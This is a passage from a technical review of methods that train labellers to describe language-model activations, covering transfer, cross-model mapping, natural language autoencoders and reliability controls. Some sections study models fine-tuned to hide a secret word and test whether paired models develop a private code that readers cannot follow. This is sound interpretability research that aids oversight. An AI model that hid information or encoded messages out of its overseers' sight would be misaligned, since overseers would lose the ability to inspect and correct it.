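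Pepper and colleagues suggest that Goodfire's labels may be better, or better suited to a chat model. The detection scores suggest that the adapter may instead have learned from those labels to be more specific, since detection tends to favour broad labels and generation tends to favour narrow ones. On Llama Scope features, the Goodfire adapters had a detection F1 of 0.677, while the scalar affine adapter trained on Llama Scope reached 0.706 and the one with a low-rank term reached 0.722.

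The low-rank term made transfer worse. With it, the adapter trained on Llama Scope scored 42.1% on Goodfire features and kept about 30% of the benefit of training. The same term had lowered the loss on held-out Llama Scope features, so choosing an adapter by validation loss would have meant picking the one that transfers less well. The extra parameters probably learned patterns in Llama Scope's labels that don't fit Goodfire's.

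### From features to topics

A topic vector summarises a whole subject, while many SAE features stand for single words, grammar or formatting.

Adapters trained on features rarely identified the right topic. On Llama, they ranked it first for 0.8% to 8.7% of the vectors, compared with 1.3% for untrained injection and up to 93.7% for adapters trained on topics. On Gemma 2 9B, they ranked it first for 0.3% to 3.2%, compared with 81.3% for the best adapter trained on topics.

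The results are less discouraging on recall@100. The two scalar affine adapters trained on Llama features had the right topic among the nearest hundred, out of nearly 50,000, for 43% to 45% of the vectors, compared with 17% for untrained injection. The adapters often identified the general area of a topic but not the topic itself.

Some of this failure comes from a difference in labelling style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the topic labels under instructions to identify each topic uniquely. The instructions gave "Heinrich Heine" as a good label and "German poet and writer of the 19th century" as a bad one, because it could describe many people. Feature labels are often this broad, so an adapter that learned to write "references to German poets" could interpret the vector correctly and still miss the right topic at recall@1.

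Style is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With a low-rank term, the adapter trained on Llama Scope had a recall@100 of only 13%, lower than untrained injection, so training on features had made topics harder to identify, even approximately.

Adapters trained on topics can handle concepts in an unfamiliar form when the vectors are of the kind they were trained on. Pepper and colleagues gave Llama a new prompt about "propagating gradients back through a neural network" and injected the resulting vector. Four of the model's five descriptions mentioned backpropagation, the standard name for this process, although the prompt didn't contain the word. The fifth named automatic differentiation, the more general technique.

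### From topics to features

Transfer from topics to features depended on the target model. On Llama, the scalar affine adapter trained on topics had hit rates of 39.3% on Llama Scope and 47.0% on Goodfire features. These are 9 to 11 points above untrained injection, roughly half the gain from training on features. The adapter was trained on no SAE features, so this is good evidence that some of what it learned applies to both kinds of vector.

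But the same adapter did worse than untrained injection at detection on Llama Scope features, with an F1 of 0.519 compared with 0.577. A likely reason is that the adapter learned to name one specific subject, which helps a model write a text that activates the feature but makes a judge reject many of the other texts that activate it.

The full-rank adapter trained on topics did worse than untrained injection on both scores for both dictionaries, although it was the best adapter for topics. Topic vectors vary mainly in about 200 directions, so training on them does little to determine how the matrix maps the thousands of other directions in which SAE features lie.

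On Gemma 2 9B, every adapter trained on topics had a lower hit rate than untrained injection:

| Adapter for Gemma 2 9B | Trained on topics | Trained on features |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar affine | 17.1% | 38.9% |
| With low-rank term | 26.1% | 32.8% |
| Full-rank | 16.5% | 37.0% |
| Untrained injection | 28.5% | 28.5% |

The difference between 26.1% and 28.5% could be due to chance, but the other two adapters trained on topics are clearly worse than no training.

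Pepper and colleagues conclude that simpler adapters generalise better, including on Gemma. Their Gemma results support this only for transfer from features to topics, where the scalar affine adapter did best. From topics to features, it did much worse than the adapter with a low-rank term. It was also weak on Gemma's topics themselves, with a recall@1 of 46.9%, so a single scale and bias may be too limited for Gemma's topic vectors.

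### Whole activations

An SAE feature is meant to stand for one concept, while the activation for a token in ordinary text combines many. Researchers also want to label whole activations, since these show what a model is representing at a particular moment.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trained a labeller only on SAE features, then tested it on two other kinds of vector. These were the full activation of a token in web text and the difference between a model's activations on two similar sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The subtraction removes most of what the sentences have in common.

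Neither kind of vector has an existing label, so the researchers relied on the simulation score. They defined the activation of a vector $\mathbf{v}$ on token $t$ as

$$a_{\mathbf{v}}(t) = \langle \mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{v} \rangle$$

where $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the token's activation in the residual stream. The dot product is high when the token's activation points in a similar direction to $\mathbf{v}$. A good label should let the simulator predict which tokens have high values. The table gives the scores, multiplied by 100:

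| Vectors | Trained labeller | Label of the nearest training feature | Untrained injection, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out SAE features | 45.1 | 33.7 | 36.4 |
| Whole activations | 49.7 | 38.9 | 43.3 |
| Activation differences | 32.0 | 18.5 | 21.0 |

The labeller had the highest score on all three kinds of vector. It beat untrained injection by 11 points on activation differences, 9 points on features and 6 points on whole activations. Differences may suit the labeller better because they isolate one change, which makes them more like features.

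All three methods scored higher on whole activations than on features, so the kind of vector affects the score whichever method produced the label. The simulator was also working outside its training data on whole activations, because it was trained to predict activations from labels for SAE features. The labeller's higher score on whole activations therefore doesn't mean that they are easier to explain.

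The number of training labels mattered more for activation differences than for whole activations. With 1,024 training features per layer, the labeller scored about 44 on whole activations, which is 89% of its final score on them and barely above untrained injection. It scored about 26 on differences, which is 81% of its final score on those and 5 points above untrained injection.

### Finding an unspoken step in the model's reasoning

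The two-hop experiment by Pepper and colleagues used whole activations to look for a bridge entity, which connects two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. For example, to complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", a model might first identify the author, Plato, who is the bridge entity.

They started with TwoHopFact, a public collection of such questions. They kept those for which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could both name the bridge entity when asked directly and answer the full question without writing out any reasoning. This left 5,546 questions, or 12% of the collection, from which they sampled 500.

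For each question, they injected every token's activation at every layer into the explanation prompt and generated ten descriptions of each activation. With 32 layers and about 20 tokens, that is roughly 6,400 descriptions per question. They counted the bridge entity as found if any description contained its name or another name for it.

| Method | Questions with the bridge entity found |
|---|---|
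| Scalar affine adapter trained on topics | 91.0% |
| Scalar affine adapter trained on Llama Scope features | 66.4% |
| Untrained injection | 56.4% |

The adapter trained on topics did better than untrained injection. On only 2 of the 500 questions, untrained injection found a bridge entity that the adapter missed. The adapter also found bridge entities across a wider range of layers and tokens, although it was trained only on topic vectors from the last token of a prompt at layer 19. This suggests that it can work at layers it was not trained on, but the test also switched from topic vectors to whole activations, so the score does not isolate the effect of changing layers.

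The adapter trained on features often described the current token instead of the larger idea, even at later layers. Pepper and colleagues attribute this to its training data, since many SAE features represent particular tokens. Training on topic labels rewards an adapter for ignoring individual words. The test also suits an adapter trained on topics because many bridge entities are people and places, much like the topics in its training data.

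The 91.0% depends on a very large number of attempts. Among questions where both methods succeeded, 4.26% of the descriptions from the adapter trained on topics contained the bridge entity (about 270 of 6,400), compared with 0.38% from untrained injection (about 24). A user who didn't know the answer would have to pick it out from thousands of descriptions that name something else.

The bridge entity might also come from the model that writes the descriptions. That model is Llama itself, which has learned that Plato wrote *The Republic*, so it might describe a vector that represents only the book as "Plato's Republic". This would count as finding the bridge entity, but it wouldn't show that Llama had represented Plato as a step towards answering "Athens". A useful control would inject activations from sentences that mention *The Republic* but don't require its author, and measure how often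 Plato appears in the descriptions.

Pepper and colleagues compared the adapter with linear probes, training one probe per layer to map an activation to the text embedding of its topic. With ten attempts per position, the best probe found 67.0% of the bridge entities and the adapter found 73.0% at its best layer. Across all layers and tokens, the probes found 85.6% and the adapter found 91.0%. A probe can't write sentences from general knowledge as Llama can, so the probes' success suggests that much of the information is in the activations. But the embeddings of *The Republic* and Plato are probably similar, so a probe might find Plato even when the activation encodes only the book.

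### Training on many kinds of question

The labellers described so far learned only to describe what a vector means. Karvonen and colleagues trained activation oracles to answer many different questions, hoping that broader training would help with unfamiliar tasks. An oracle's prompt contains a layer number, one or more placeholder tokens that receive activations, and a question in ordinary language, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

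The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Predict the words before or after the tokens whose activations it receives |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions about a text, for example about its sentiment or verb tense |
| System prompts | 64,000 | Answer questions about a chatbot's instructions, for example about the tone it should use |

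For the open models, the activations come equally from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model. Some examples contain the activation of a single token, and others contain the activations of several consecutive tokens. Context prediction can use any collection of documents because the right answer is already in the text, so no labels are needed.

To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Karvonen and colleagues compared training sets of the same size on Qwen3-8B. An oracle trained on 400,000 examples of classification, system prompts and context prediction did better on most tests than one trained on the same number of examples without context prediction. Context prediction therefore helped with other tasks even when it replaced more direct question-and-answer training. Using the full million examples improved the results further.

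The oracles also answered questions from seven classification datasets that were not in their training data, on subjects such as news categories and languages, while untrained models scored close to chance. The oracles interpreted differences between models' activations before and after fine-tuning about as well as a specialised method, although they had not been trained on such vectors.

SAE features were a harder test. He and colleagues included activation oracles as a baseline in their experiments, and the table gives averages over the same six layers:

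| Labels | Generation accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracles | 23.4% | 49.7% | 60.2% |
| Neuronpedia default | 27.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| SAEExplainer | 48.6% | 73.5% | 67.1% |

The oracles had lower generation accuracy than Neuronpedia's default labels in all six layers, and SAEExplainer's was more than twice as high on average. The oracles had slightly better output scores than Neuronpedia's labels in four of the six layers.

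SAEExplainer had the advantage of training on each dictionary it was tested on, with feedback from a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues left SAE features out of their final training data, and context prediction has no direct equivalent for these features, since a decoder direction doesn't come from a particular text. If the oracles in this comparison were trained the same way, coming within 4 points of Neuronpedia's generation accuracy is a reasonable result for a kind of vector they weren't trained on. On Gemma 2 9B, the only target model that appears in both papers, they were less than a point behind.

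Broad training therefore carries over to features to some extent, but for labelling a dictionary it is a poor substitute for training on features.

### Results by type of change

The table below compares labellers tested on unfamiliar vectors with labellers trained for the task and with untrained injection. Scores can be compared only within a row, and a dash marks a comparison the researchers did not report. The first row is for reference, since the adapter was trained on every layer in the test.

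| Change | Score | Labeller after the change | Labeller trained for the task | Untrained injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for all Llama layers | Hit rate, any of four | 65.7% | 64.7% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 3 dictionary of 262,000 features to one of 65,000 | Reference agreement | 64.4% | – | – |
| Goodfire to Llama Scope | Hit rate | 47.6% | 46.1% | 30.1% |
| Llama Scope to Goodfire | Hit rate | 52.1% | 59.2% | 36.4% |
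| Topics to Goodfire features | Hit rate | 32.0% to 47.0% | 59.2% | 36.4% |
| Topics to features, Gemma 2 9B | Hit rate | 16.5% to 26.1% | 38.9% | 28.5% |
| Features to topics, Llama | Recall@1 | 0.8% to 8.7% | 93.7% | 1.3% |
| Features to whole activations | Simulation | 49.7 | – | 43.3 |
| Features to activation differences | Simulation | 32.0 | – | 21.0 |
| Topics to two-hop questions | Bridge entity found | 91.0% | – | 56.4% |
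| Features to two-hop questions | Bridge entity found | 66.4% | – | 56.4% |
| Activation oracles to SAE features | Generation accuracy | 23.4% | 48.6% | – |

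## Does a labeller work on a different model?

Researchers have repeated the training procedure on several families of models, and it usually works. They have also trained one model to label another's features, which works best when the two models have similar activations. There is much less evidence that a finished labeller works on a new model without new labels, and most of it comes from models closely related to the original.

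MILAN could label neurons in unfamiliar vision networks because it worked from images, which have the same form whichever network is being studied. A labeller that reads vectors is harder to transfer to another model. Two language models may both have a feature for city names, but nothing in their training makes them store it in the same direction, and their vectors may have different numbers of dimensions.

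### Training a new labeller for each model

Adapters, fine-tuned labellers and labellers trained with feedback have all worked on both Llama and Gemma, although the adapters' gains were smaller on Gemma.

Pepper and colleagues found no good public dictionary of SAE features for Qwen, so they used only topic vectors. Their best adapter for Qwen-2.5-7B placed the right topic among the nearest hundred for 95% of the vectors, compared with 3% for untrained injection. The procedure therefore works on Qwen's topic vectors, but they did not test it on Qwen's SAE features.

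They also trained adapters for four Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the results improved with size. Larger models may contain more information about the topics, so the researchers also asked each model to describe every topic without naming it, and scored these descriptions in the same way. Those scores levelled off at the middle model sizes, while the adapters' scores kept rising. Part of that rise may come from larger adapters, since a full-rank adapter has more parameters when the model's vectors are wider. The 14B and 32B models have vectors of the same width, and recall@1 at the best layer fell from 39.9% for the 14B model to 32.3% for the 32B model, although the average across layers still rose.

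All of these labellers needed new training labels for each model.

### Does a model label its own features best?

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* proposes the "privileged access hypothesis", which is that a model trained to explain its own computations can do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

They tested the hypothesis by training several models to label the features of Llama-3.1-8B:

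- Llama-3-8B, the target's predecessor, has the same architecture and very similar training.
- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the target after further training to follow instructions.
- Qwen3-8B is about the same size but comes from a different developer.
- Llama-3.1-70B is a much larger and more capable model from the target's own family.

The 70B model's vectors have 8,192 numbers and the target's have 4,096, so the labeller needs a projection, a matrix that converts the target's vectors to the right width. The researchers used a separate projection for each layer of the target, started each from random numbers and trained it along with the labeller. They did the same for Qwen3-8B, although its vectors are as wide as the target's. For a second version of the 70B labeller, they first trained the projections on ordinary web text to bring the target's projected activations as close as possible to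 the 70B model's own.

The table shows the judge's rating for held-out features and the simulation scores for three kinds of vector, all multiplied by 100:

| Labeller for Llama-3.1-8B | Judge's rating | Features | Whole activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fully fine-tuned | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
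| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Untrained injection, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Qwen and the 70B model did worse than the target's copy on most measures, so size alone does not make a better labeller. But Llama-3-8B did as well as the target itself, within the margin of error. It is a different model with no special access to Llama-3.1-8B's computations, so the hypothesis, read literally, fails here.

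### Similar activations or self-access?

The researchers suggest that a labeller's accuracy depends on how similar its activations are to the target's. When both models process the same text, the similarity is 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for its instruction-tuned version, 21% for the 70B model with its pre-trained projection, and 0.1% for Qwen. A model with similar activations already processes the target's vectors in roughly the right way, while other models first have to learn to translate them.

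The two versions of the 70B labeller are the best evidence for this, because they differ only in whether the projection was pre-trained. The fair comparison is with the LoRA version of the target, since the 70B model was also trained with LoRA. Pre-training the projection closed 84% of the gap to that version in the judge's rating and 93% in the simulation score for features.

However, the random projection was an especially severe handicap. The researchers trained it with LoRA, which can make only low-rank changes to a matrix, so much of the projection must have stayed random. Full fine-tuning could change Qwen's whole projection, which may be why Qwen did better than the first 70B version. A pre-trained projection might have helped Qwen too, but the researchers did not try one.

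The similarity scores are weaker evidence because they compare activations number by number. Two models could represent the same concepts in a different order and score zero, so Qwen's 0.1% similarity to Llama doesn't mean that the two share no concepts. With a learned projection, Qwen labelled Llama's features only about 6 points less accurately than Llama did.

The other models fell much further behind on vectors unlike those in training. On whole activations, Qwen scored 21.1 and the 70B model scored 33.8 even with its pre-trained projection, while the untrained target model scored 43.3. A labeller from another family can apparently learn to translate SAE features without learning a translation that works for the rest of the activation space.

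Qwen also needed more labels. With 1,024 training features per layer, it reached 35% of its final rating, compared with 71% for Llama. This may be partly because each layer's projection had learned from only 1,024 vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If the vectors pointed in random directions, about three quarters of a new vector's squared length would lie outside the directions seen in training, where the projection was still close to random. This would slow any model that started with a random projection, whether or not self-access exists.

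The smaller experiment on Gemma 2 9B also counts against the hypothesis, because the instruction-tuned version scored higher than a copy of the target itself (57.1 compared with 43.5). The researchers attribute this to abilities gained in instruction tuning, which seem to have outweighed a slight mismatch in activations. Similar activations still mattered on Gemma, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, barely above the 33.1 from copying the label of the nearest feature in the same layer.

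Two tasks that don't involve labels give self-access more support. In one, the researchers replaced some of a model's activations while it processed a sentence, and the explainer had to predict how the answer would change. The table shows the share of predictions that were exactly right:

| Model explained | Explained by Qwen3-8B | Explained by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
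| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 48.6% |

Each model was better at explaining itself, so a difference in capability can't explain the result. But most of this skill did not come from reading the injected vector. When trained without the vector, Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself and Llama scored 45.2% on itself. Both scores are higher than the other model's score with the vector.

In the second task, which involved no vectors, the explainer had to predict how a model would answer a multiple-choice question if a hint were removed. Qwen was right about itself 83.4% of the time, and Llama was right about Qwen 58.1% of the time. A copy of a model has an advantage here because it can work out its own answer to the question. This is a kind of self-access, but it doesn't imply that a model can describe its own features better than a closely related model can.

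Similarity is the better explanation of the results so far for feature labels. The case would be much stronger with a missing control, in which a copy of Llama-3.1-8B receives its own vectors through a random projection. If similarity explains Llama's advantage over Qwen, this labeller should lose most of it.

Every model would need its own labeller if only the target model could label its features well, but if similarity to the target model is enough, a good map between two models should let them share one.

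### Mapping features from a small model to a large one

*SAEVerbalizer* tests such a map. The researchers used their best labeller, for layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on features from the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions, without training it further.

To learn each map, they ran the same web text through the small model and the large one. The two models split text into the same tokens, so every token produced a pair of activations, $\mathbf{x}$ from the small model and $\mathbf{y}$ from the large one. Both came from about a quarter of the way through their models. The researchers then fitted a matrix $W$ and a bias $\mathbf{b}$ to minimise

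$$\lVert W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b} - \mathbf{y} \rVert^2$$

averaged over millions of tokens. This requires no labels and leaves both language models unchanged.

The map learns from whole activations, but a feature is a direction that the small model adds to an activation. The right translation is therefore the change that the feature causes in the map's output:

$$\big(W(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{v}) + \mathbf{b}\big) - \big(W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}\big) = W\mathbf{v}$$

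The bias appears in both terms and cancels. Suppose the map swaps the two numbers in a vector and then adds (5, 0). An activation of (1, 2) becomes (7, 1). Adding the feature (1, 0) to that activation gives (2, 2), which becomes (7, 2). The feature changes the output by (0, 1), which is the feature with its numbers swapped. Putting the feature through the whole map would instead give (5, 1), which is mostly the bias.

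The Gemma labeller does not need a bias because it has already learned to write labels, unlike the frozen model that Pepper and colleagues used with their adapters.

The table compares the large labeller with labellers that the researchers trained directly on the small models' features. The scores are the share of labels that agreed with the reference:

| Features from | Labeller | Training standard | Gold standard | Gold standard, start of dictionary |
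|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1B, 12,000 labels | 19.6% | 14.6% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1B, 24,000 labels | 17.6% | 14.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27B with map | 18.2% | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B, 12,000 labels | 32.9% | 35.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B, 24,000 labels | 37.6% | 39.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27B with map | 32.8% | 32.1% | 49.0% |

The researchers compare the mapped labeller only with the versions trained on 24,000 labels, and report a gain for the 1B model. The gain is small, and on the training-standard sample the 1B labeller trained on 12,000 labels did slightly better than the mapped one, so calling the 1B result a tie is safer. On the 4B model, the mapped labeller was 5 to 7 points behind the one trained on 24,000 labels and close to the one trained on 12,000.

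The result is still useful because, by fitting one matrix, a researcher gets labels about as good as those from a labeller trained on 12,000 carefully filtered examples. But the method did use some labels from the small models. Every 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested the map on the 200 features from the start of the dictionary and kept the version that scored highest. The last column therefore overstates how well the mapped labeller would do on new features.

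The large labeller's scores on the small models are low compared with its score on its own model, where it agreed with the reference for 52.3% of features in the training-standard sample. The map may distort the features, or the small models' features may be harder to label. Training the 27B labeller directly on mapped features would help distinguish these explanations, because training could correct for a distortion but not for features that have no clear meaning.

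All three models belong to the Gemma 3 family and share the same tokens, so their activations can be paired token by token. A map between Gemma and Llama, for example, would need another way to match activations.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids the need for feature labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the target model together. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain a good deal of information about it.

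The Anthropic team measures this with the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the original activation, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is its reconstruction and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A reconstructor that always produced $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$, regardless of the description, would score 0.

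Unmodified copies of the model have never received an activation from a later layer as a token, so they write nonsense when given one. The first of the two training stages is therefore supervised training on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises the text up to a given token, the verbalizer learns to write that summary from the token's activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This brings the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4.

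The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions. After training, the NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two models could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

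The descriptions also contain many false details, and the rate of false claims did not fall during training. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

An NLA's output is also longer than a feature label. It usually describes the text's genre, its subject and what might come next, because NLAs are trained on whole activations from running text.

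### Reusing an NLA on fine-tuned models

Each NLA is trained for one layer of one model, and training a new one takes a lot of compute. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether NLAs still work after the target model is fine-tuned. They used NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, two sizes of Gemma 3 and Llama-3.3-70B. For each model, they had 20 fine-tuned versions, each trained to hide a different secret word.

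They compared the FVE for the fine-tuned versions with the FVE for the original model, using neutral prompts and prompts about the secret word:

| Original model | Change in FVE, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, prompts about the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.08 | −0.31 |

The NLAs for Qwen and Gemma carried over with little or no loss. The Llama NLA lost much more, partly because fine-tuning had moved Llama's activations further, but its FVE was still about as high as that of the original Qwen model.

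An NLA can fail on a model that has had heavier training, even if that model shares a base model with the one the NLA was trained on. Qwen2.5-Coder comes from the same base model as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but was trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. The original NLA could not reconstruct its activations.

The NLA could also achieve a high FVE while missing the secret, because most of an activation on a neutral prompt may be the same before and after fine-tuning. To isolate what had changed, Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned one's and had the NLA describe the difference. For most of the fine-tuned models, the description at some token position contained the secret word, even though the word was never in the prompts. In a control, most secret words appeared far more often in descriptions of the model with that secret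 than in descriptions of the others. The exceptions were "book" and "song", which tended to appear in the descriptions of every model.

Single descriptions were much less reliable. On seven held-out versions of Qwen, the NLA named the right word in only 9% of descriptions across all token positions. Further reinforcement learning on differences, with a bonus for naming the secret, raised this to 36%. On Gemma 3 12B, the same training raised the rate only from 6% to 10%.

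### From Qwen to Gemma

A small experiment from 2026 combined an NLA with a map between two unrelated model families. It appeared on an internet forum in two versions that report the same features and results, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The experimenter took 45 SAE features from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, on subjects such as war, music, cooking and medicine. The experimenter then used a linear map to convert their decoder directions into directions in layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B, and Gemma's NLA described them. To fit the map, the experimenter averaged each model's activations over each of 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, so the models did not need to share tokens.

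Qwen's own NLA described the same features without a map, and its descriptions served as the reference. The score was the similarity between Gemma's and Qwen's descriptions of a feature, minus the average similarity between Gemma's description and Qwen's descriptions of the other features. Subtracting the average corrects for the similar style of all NLA descriptions. A score of zero would mean that the mapping had preserved nothing specific to the feature.

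The average score was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.21. It rose to 0.21 when the experimenter mixed each mapped direction with Gemma's average activation to make it more like the vectors the NLA was trained on. Some information about the features clearly reached Gemma.

It is harder to judge how well the labeller works on a different model. The features came from very different subjects, so even a description that conveyed only the broad topic, such as food, would raise the score. Gemma's description of one feature, which Neuronpedia labels "food and recipes", was about cooking mushrooms. A reader without the original label would have taken it for a mushroom feature. The reference descriptions also come from an NLA that was never trained on SAE features, so agreement with them doesn't show that either description is right.

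On held-out sentences, the mapped activations had a cosine similarity of 0.87 to Gemma's real ones, but this may be weak evidence about individual features. Averaged activations tend to point in similar directions whatever the sentence is about, so a map could score well by reproducing only what they have in common. A stricter test would use several hundred features, include close neighbours such as baking and frying, and check the descriptions against the texts that activate each feature in Qwen.

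## How far can the labels be trusted?

A trained labeller produces a label for any vector it receives, even a meaningless one, and a wrong label is usually as fluent as a correct one. A label may repeat an error from the labeller's teacher, or it may be correct but fit many other features too. The labeller can also fail in ways that the usual scores don't detect.

### Labels that come from habit

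If a vector has little effect, a labeller produces a label typical of its training data. In the zero-vector test by Pepper and colleagues, further samples from the Llama Scope adapter included "numerical values and measurements", "references to software development" and "technical terms related to databases". Many real features have labels like these, so a reader can't tell from the wording that there was no feature.

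Precise labels are no more reliable than vague ones. An adapter trained on topics for Qwen-2.5-14B described the zero vector, which contains no feature, as "the 1976 outbreak of the Ebola virus in Zaire". The equivalent adapter for Llama tended to produce labels about Russian writers and film-makers.

A user can generate 20 or so labels from the zero vector to see which labels the labeller tends to produce by default. A label on that list may still be right, since some features do represent numerical values, but it needs more evidence than other labels.

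Very weak vectors have a similar effect. In the experiment with labels in capitals, the labels for 63% of features lost their capitals between strengths 2.1 and 3.4, and nearly all the others lost them one step earlier or later. So the vector starts to outweigh the adapter's bias at about the same strength for most features, and a user needs to find that strength only once per adapter.

Detection scoring can favour labels written at weak injection strengths. For each of two adapters, Pepper and colleagues looked at the 20 features on which detection and generation disagreed most. In 17 of the 20 cases, the label that did best on generation came from a stronger injection than the one that did best on detection. One label written at strength 0.5, "Syntactic formatting patterns in programming languages", had a detection F1 of 0.95, but no text written from it activated the feature. These are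 extreme cases from a sample of 1,000 features, but they show that a label can do well on detection even when it depends more on the bias than on the vector.

The weak-vector test in *SAEVerbalizer* is harder to interpret. When a labeller was trained and tested at a strength of 0.01, its labels still agreed with the reference for 44.5% of features from the start of the dictionary and 16.2% of gold-standard features from the whole dictionary. The labeller may have learned to detect very faint vectors, or it may have written common labels that a lenient judge accepted by chance. The test did not include a strength of zero, which would show how often the judge accepts labels by chance.

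Shuffling the references would also show how much of a labeller's score depends on the vector. In this test, the judge compares each label with the reference for a different, randomly chosen feature. If the labels agree with their own references 52% of the time and with shuffled ones 5% of the time, nearly all of the score depends on the vector. If they agreed with shuffled references 30% of the time, more than half of the score would be due to chance.

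*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) is a good model for such controls, although it concerns moving activations between models, not labelling. Each control tests one rival explanation. Random vectors of the right length reduced accuracy to zero, so matching the length was not enough. Translated activations from the wrong examples also failed, so the result depended on which example an activation came from. The equivalent controls for a labeller are a random vector of the same length as the feature's and the vector of another feature.

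### Descriptions that only repeat the input text

Labellers that work on whole activations can also look better than they are, because an activation contains much of the text that the target model has just processed. A labeller could recover that text and answer from its own general knowledge, without learning anything about what the target model did with it.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier benchmarks could detect if a method conveys privileged information, meaning information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They studied Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a forerunner of activation oracles that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or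 an athlete's sport. As a text-only baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question but no activations.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

On Llama, LIT did significantly better than the text-only baseline for athletes' sports and positions, but its average score was no higher than the baseline's. A good score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a method has extracted any information beyond what is in the text.

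Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contain enough of the text for this shortcut to work. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15. A second model answered the questions from the rebuilt text alone and averaged 64%, the same as LIT. With the activation of only one token, the rebuilt text was much worse and the best average was about 31%. Patchscopes averaged 38% with a single token when it was marked right if any of 32 outputs contained the answer, but only 10% with one output.

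The experiment doesn't prove that LIT rebuilds the text, only that doing so would be enough to reach its score.

### When the labeller and the target know different things

A stronger test needs facts that were in the target model's training data but not in the labeller's. Li and colleagues invented people, each with six attributes such as a home country and a favourite food, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. They then tested whether LIT and Patchscopes could recover the attributes from the target's activations as it processed questions about these people.

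In the first version, each person's attributes fit the background their name suggested, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%. The answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so the labeller was mostly relying on the names. With entirely invented names and attributes, both methods scored zero on all six.

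They also tested the reverse case, using a labeller that had learned about the invented people and a target that had not. If the labels reflected only the target's knowledge, their accuracy should be no better than guessing. LIT's accuracy ranged from 12% for countries to 45% for favourite foods. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would be right at least 10% of the time. The 12% could therefore be the result of guessing, but the 45% suggests that the labels drew on the labeller's own knowledge.

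### Replies to the critique

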